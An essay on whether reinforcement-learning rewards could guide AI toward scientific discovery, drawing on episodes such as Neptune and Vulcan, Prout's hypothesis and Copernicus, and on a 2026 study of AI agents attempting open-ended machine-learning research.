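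Nielsen gives an example of an experiment that did not settle which theory was right. Physicists in the 1880s thought that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and in 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to detect the "wind" that the earth's motion through the ether should produce. They found none. This ruled out some theories of the ether but not others, and Michelson believed in the ether until he died. Hendrik Lorentz worked out equations that kept the ether, and Einstein's special relativity later gave the same equations a different meaning. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories would have received the same reward for agreeing with the 1887 result.

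Patel's account of his longest delay, the wait to test Aristarchus of Samos's theory that the earth goes round the sun, needs correcting. Patel places Aristarchus in the second century BC and says that Athenians dismissed the theory because the stars did not appear to shift as the earth moved. Nobody measured this shift, called stellar parallax, until 1838. *Aristarchus Of Samos* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, dates his life to about 310–230 BC and says that his theory never attracted much attention. It suggests several reasons, including the missing parallax, religion, Aristotle's physics and the convenience of calculating from a stationary earth. The astronomers it refers to worked in Alexandria, not Athens. The two thousand years before 1838 are therefore a poor example of a theory waiting for its test.

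### The same answer for Uranus and Mercury

Patel and Nielsen give the better example of two planets that strayed from the paths Newton's theory predicted. The first was Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier assumed an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. The second was Mercury, whose oval orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

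Suppose a policy reads the accepted theory and the measurements of a planet that departs from its predicted orbit, then has to explain the discrepancy. It can blame an unseen planet, faulty measurements or the law of gravity. Because the correct explanations are now known, this is ordinary RLVR, and "unseen planet" earns 1 for Uranus and 0 for Mercury. A nineteenth-century designer did not know the answer for Mercury and would have needed a reward based on what people knew at the time.

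The quickest reward would depend on whether the proposed planet accounts for the deviation, which an astronomer could work out on paper. It would have been 1 in both cases. For Mercury, it would also have been too easy to get, because the discrepancy was a single number. Either a light planet near Mercury or a heavier one closer to the sun could produce the extra 43 arcseconds.

A reward based on past experience would have favoured Vulcan even more strongly, because Neptune was the precedent. Most anomalies have dull explanations. In the 1990s, for example, some people noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been, and one exciting possibility was that general relativity had failed. The accepted explanation is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Nielsen says, as a figure of speech rather than a count, that 99.9 per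 cent of apparent exceptions end this way. Training on past cases would therefore teach a model to favour dull explanations.

Suppose a policy samples eight answers for each of 1,000 anomalies, and in each group seven answers look for an overlooked cause and one proposes a new law. In 999 cases the new law gets a reward of 0 and the others get 1, so GRPO gives the new law an advantage of −2.65. In the remaining case its advantage is +2.65. The average is about −2.64, so training would soon stop the policy from proposing new laws, even though Mercury's anomaly required one. The reward is right to favour a policy that never proposes a new law, since that policy is correct 99.9 per cent of the time. The reward is misspecified only if the designer wants the discoveries in the other 0.1 per cent.

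Astronomers could have distinguished the two cases with a telescope, but only after the policy had answered. If the reward is 1 when astronomers find the planet within 20 years, the Neptune hypothesis earns it and the Vulcan hypothesis doesn't. Patel objects that a failed search settles little. A defender of Newton's theory could say that the planet is too small to see and build a bigger telescope, then suggest that dust hides it, then blame a magnetic field for disturbing the instruments. Any of these explanations might have been true. A deadline prevents them from delaying the verdict indefinitely, but it also denies the reward to some correct predictions because the planets are hard to find.

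The deadline's second weakness is that it can only take the reward away from Vulcan. If every other explanation the policy could generate was also wrong, they would all earn 0, and training could not reinforce general relativity until the policy produced something like it.

From 1905, checking Newton's theory of gravity against special relativity did point towards a new law. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Nielsen writes that this conflict forced Einstein to look for a new theory of gravity. A reward for finding contradictions between accepted theories would have cast doubt on Newton's law ten years before general relativity, without any new observation. Nobody knew of this contradiction in 1846, so the same reward would have given astronomers no reason to abandon Newton's law because of Uranus's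 orbit.

This is probably the best reward for separating the two cases, but it identifies a problem without solving it. According to Nielsen, the simplest repairs did not work, and the theory went through some ugly intermediate stages. A policy trained to improve its score at every step might have abandoned the theory during those stages.

### Keeping unlikely ideas alive

Nielsen concludes that nobody could have known in advance which explanation was right, so science had to pursue both. Patel adds that a community of AI scientists would need members with different biases, each stubborn enough to follow an idea for decades.

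In 1815, Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Most measurements fitted, but chlorine came out at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities that no chemical reaction could remove, then suggested that weights might come in halves. Better measurements gave 35.46, which fitted the theory even less well. It took scientists most of a century to learn that they had been weighing a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight but behave alike in chemical reactions. Until then, a reward for agreeing with the latest measurements would have penalized a largely correct idea.

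Standard training discourages this kind of persistence. If each answer is rewarded separately, the policy does best by always giving the most likely explanation, so every copy of it works on the same idea. A designer could instead reward a group of answers for covering several explanations, but someone would still have to decide how many failures an idea may survive before the group drops it. The limit would have had to be very high for Prout's idea to survive.

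### Copernicus and a reward for accuracy

A more obvious reward for a theory is the accuracy of its predictions. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system with the sun at the centre. Its rival was Ptolemy's ancient system, in which the planets go round the earth on combinations of circles. Patel writes that Copernicus's system was less accurate, because astronomers had spent centuries correcting Ptolemy's with extra circles called epicycles, and that it wasn't simpler either.

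Historians support only part of this. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century predictions with positions calculated by computer. The errors were about the same size before and after Copernicus, reaching roughly 5 degrees for Mars in both systems. Gingerich also found that astronomers around 1500 were still using Ptolemy's original design, and he calls the version with added epicycles a "latter-day myth". Patel is right about simplicity, since Copernicus needed 18 circles to predict how far along its path each body had moved, while Ptolemy needed 15. Gingerich was disputing Thomas Kuhn's view that Ptolemaic astronomy was in crisis. *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (2023) reassesses Gingerich's criticisms.

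Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's comparisons of the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems with his own observations between 1564 and 1601. On the first date, the Ptolemaic prediction for Saturn was off by 7 arcminutes and the Copernican one by 2 degrees 24 arcminutes. For Mars, the Ptolemaic error was 2 degrees 40 arcminutes and the Copernican error 1 degree 8 arcminutes. Each system was closer for two of the four planets. In the later records, the Copernican system was usually closer for Mars and Jupiter, and the Ptolemaic system for Venus and the sun.

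If the reward went to whichever system came closer, the policy's choice would depend on the mix of planets in its training set. Neither system could be consistently accurate, because both built their orbits from circles, and Johannes Kepler did not publish his discovery that the orbits are ellipses until 1609. Patel's argument therefore still holds after the correction. Even if accuracy doesn't favour the wrong theory, it is useless as a reward when both theories score about the same, because training then doesn't push the policy towards either one.

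If a reward for simplicity had been used to choose between Ptolemy and Copernicus in 1543, the result would have depended on what its designer counted. Counting circles would have favoured Ptolemy. Counting adjustable orbit sizes would have favoured Copernicus, because an astronomer can enlarge or shrink each planet's orbit separately in Ptolemy's system, whereas the relative sizes are fixed in Copernicus's. Gingerich calls this a profound simplification and thinks that such harmonies, rather than new observations, inspired Copernicus. To choose between the two counts, the designer would have needed the judgement that the reward was supposed to replace.

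A clear test came 67 years later, when Galileo observed Venus through a telescope. Gingerich explains in *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* that Venus showed a full set of phases like the moon's, so it had to orbit the sun and Ptolemy's arrangement was wrong. But the observation did not prove Copernicus right. Brahe had devised a third system, which *The Copernican Revolution* describes as keeping the earth still at the centre. Patel notes that its planets circled the sun while the sun circled the earth, so it implied the same phases. Gingerich has some sympathy for astronomers who withheld judgement until they had the evidence. A reward that forced a choice in 1543 would have penalised this caution.

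### The parts of science that a program can check

These examples come from rare changes of theory, and most scientific work is easier to check. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that more tasks are verifiable than one might think, once their component parts are counted. The discovery of Neptune fits this view, because other astronomers could check Le Verrier's calculation and then look for the planet. Even general relativity was quick to test against Mercury's 43 arcseconds once Einstein had written it down.

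Mathematics is the strongest case, because the proof checker Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. The investment firm Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained with rewards from Lean instead of human graders. Formal checking overcomes the difficulty that led DeepSeek to leave proofs out of R1's training. Lean's verdict arrives quickly and doesn't depend on how persuasive the writing is, and no later observation will overturn it.

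Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, so a trivial theorem earns the same reward as a deep one. In physics, a valid derivation can start from a false premise. The calculation that predicted Vulcan could have passed a perfect check of its mathematics, because the mistake was in the law of gravity it assumed. Machine-checked proof is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can help with the deductive part of science, but it doesn't address the choice between theories.

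Outside mathematics, somebody also has to produce the answers that the checker uses. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably AI's best-known success in science. Nielsen points out that it relied on about 180,000 protein structures, which experimenters had spent decades and several billion dollars obtaining. According to Wing, companies such as Periodic Labs are building robotic laboratories so that experimental results can serve directly as rewards. This may work well for a new material that a robot can make and test, but it would not have helped with Mercury, where scientists lacked a theory to test.

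### Learning taste from noisy feedback

Another objection to Patel is that verification isn't the main bottleneck. People develop scientific taste, a sense of which projects deserve years of work, from feedback that is late, partial and often wrong. On this view, outside rewards only have to keep a learner's own judgement roughly on course, and control over one's own exploration matters more. A student learns something about picking questions by picking one, designing an experiment and watching it fail, but carrying out somebody else's design teaches mainly execution. Language models spend most of their training predicting text that people wrote, so they get little practice at choosing what to investigate.

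An experiment by Held and Hein gives this idea some support. They raised pairs of kittens with the same visual experience, but one kitten in each pair walked around while the other rode in a carrier. Only the kittens that walked learned to coordinate sight and movement normally. But a walking kitten gets feedback on every step, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from results that arrive decades later.

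The history of physics supports the claim that people can judge well without a decisive test. Patel notes that physicists adopted special relativity before experiments favoured it over Lorentz's interpretation. Nielsen dates the first strong evidence of this kind to about 1940, when measurements showed that particles called muons decay more slowly when they move fast, as special relativity predicts.

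It is harder to show that control over exploration made the difference. Lorentz, Poincaré and Michelson were as free as Einstein to choose their questions and had more experience, but none of them fully accepted his view. Nielsen suggests that their expertise may have held them back. Isaac Newton is an even clearer case, because he controlled his exploration in physics and in his work on magic and theology, but got useful feedback from the world only in physics. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview quotes an essay by John Maynard Keynes, who found the same careful method in Newton's writings on magic and theology as in his physics, and dated nearly all of those writings to the same 25 years as the physics.

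Random errors in feedback mostly slow learning down, but misleading feedback moves a learner further from the right answer. The evidence on Prout's idea, and on a new law of gravity after Neptune's discovery, was misleading for decades. Freedom to choose projects would not have protected a learner who trusted it.

The argument could still be right about how to train models. In a fair test, one model would choose its own research projects while another worked on assigned ones. Both would receive the same kind of reward, and researchers would then compare the questions the two models chose afterwards. Each project would still need some reward at the end.

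### What agents do with an open question

Models would not need a reward for choosing theories if what they learn from checkable tasks carried over to that choice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, largely expects this. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gives a 90 per cent chance that within ten years AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". About half of his remaining doubt concerns disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan. The rest concerns tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, or writing a novel.

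When Patel suggested that this doubt implied a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei replied that models already generalize substantially from verifiable tasks to others. He said that in the less likely outcome, they would master all verifiable tasks but only some of the others. He offered no measurements in that exchange, and he runs a company that sells such models. Still, this is notable as the main technical doubt of someone so confident.

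*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so no model could have seen the answers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, could detect that new data differ from the data it normally handles. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

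| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested these on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the results were weak.

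The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it began arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Prout's followers defended his idea against bad measurements for most of a century, whereas these agents gave up their best ideas within hours because of tests too weak to settle anything. They then kept their negative conclusions through repeated rounds of criticism, mostly by adding caveats.

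Kirgis and colleagues' evidence is early and comes from only five runs on the same two questions. Two were pilots that they considered too poor to send to the authors. A run on the TabPFN question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same failings, although it found a real-world dataset. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They didn't compare training methods, so the results don't show that verifiable rewards caused the failures.

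An AI reviewer might give research a faster reward. The agents sent their drafts to one, which never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But they can't tell whether theirs recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, in which case a policy would learn nothing from it.

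To find out, researchers would have to show the reviewer good papers as well, and experts don't always agree on which papers are good. NeurIPS ran one experiment in 2014 and another in 2021 in which two committees judged the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review process.
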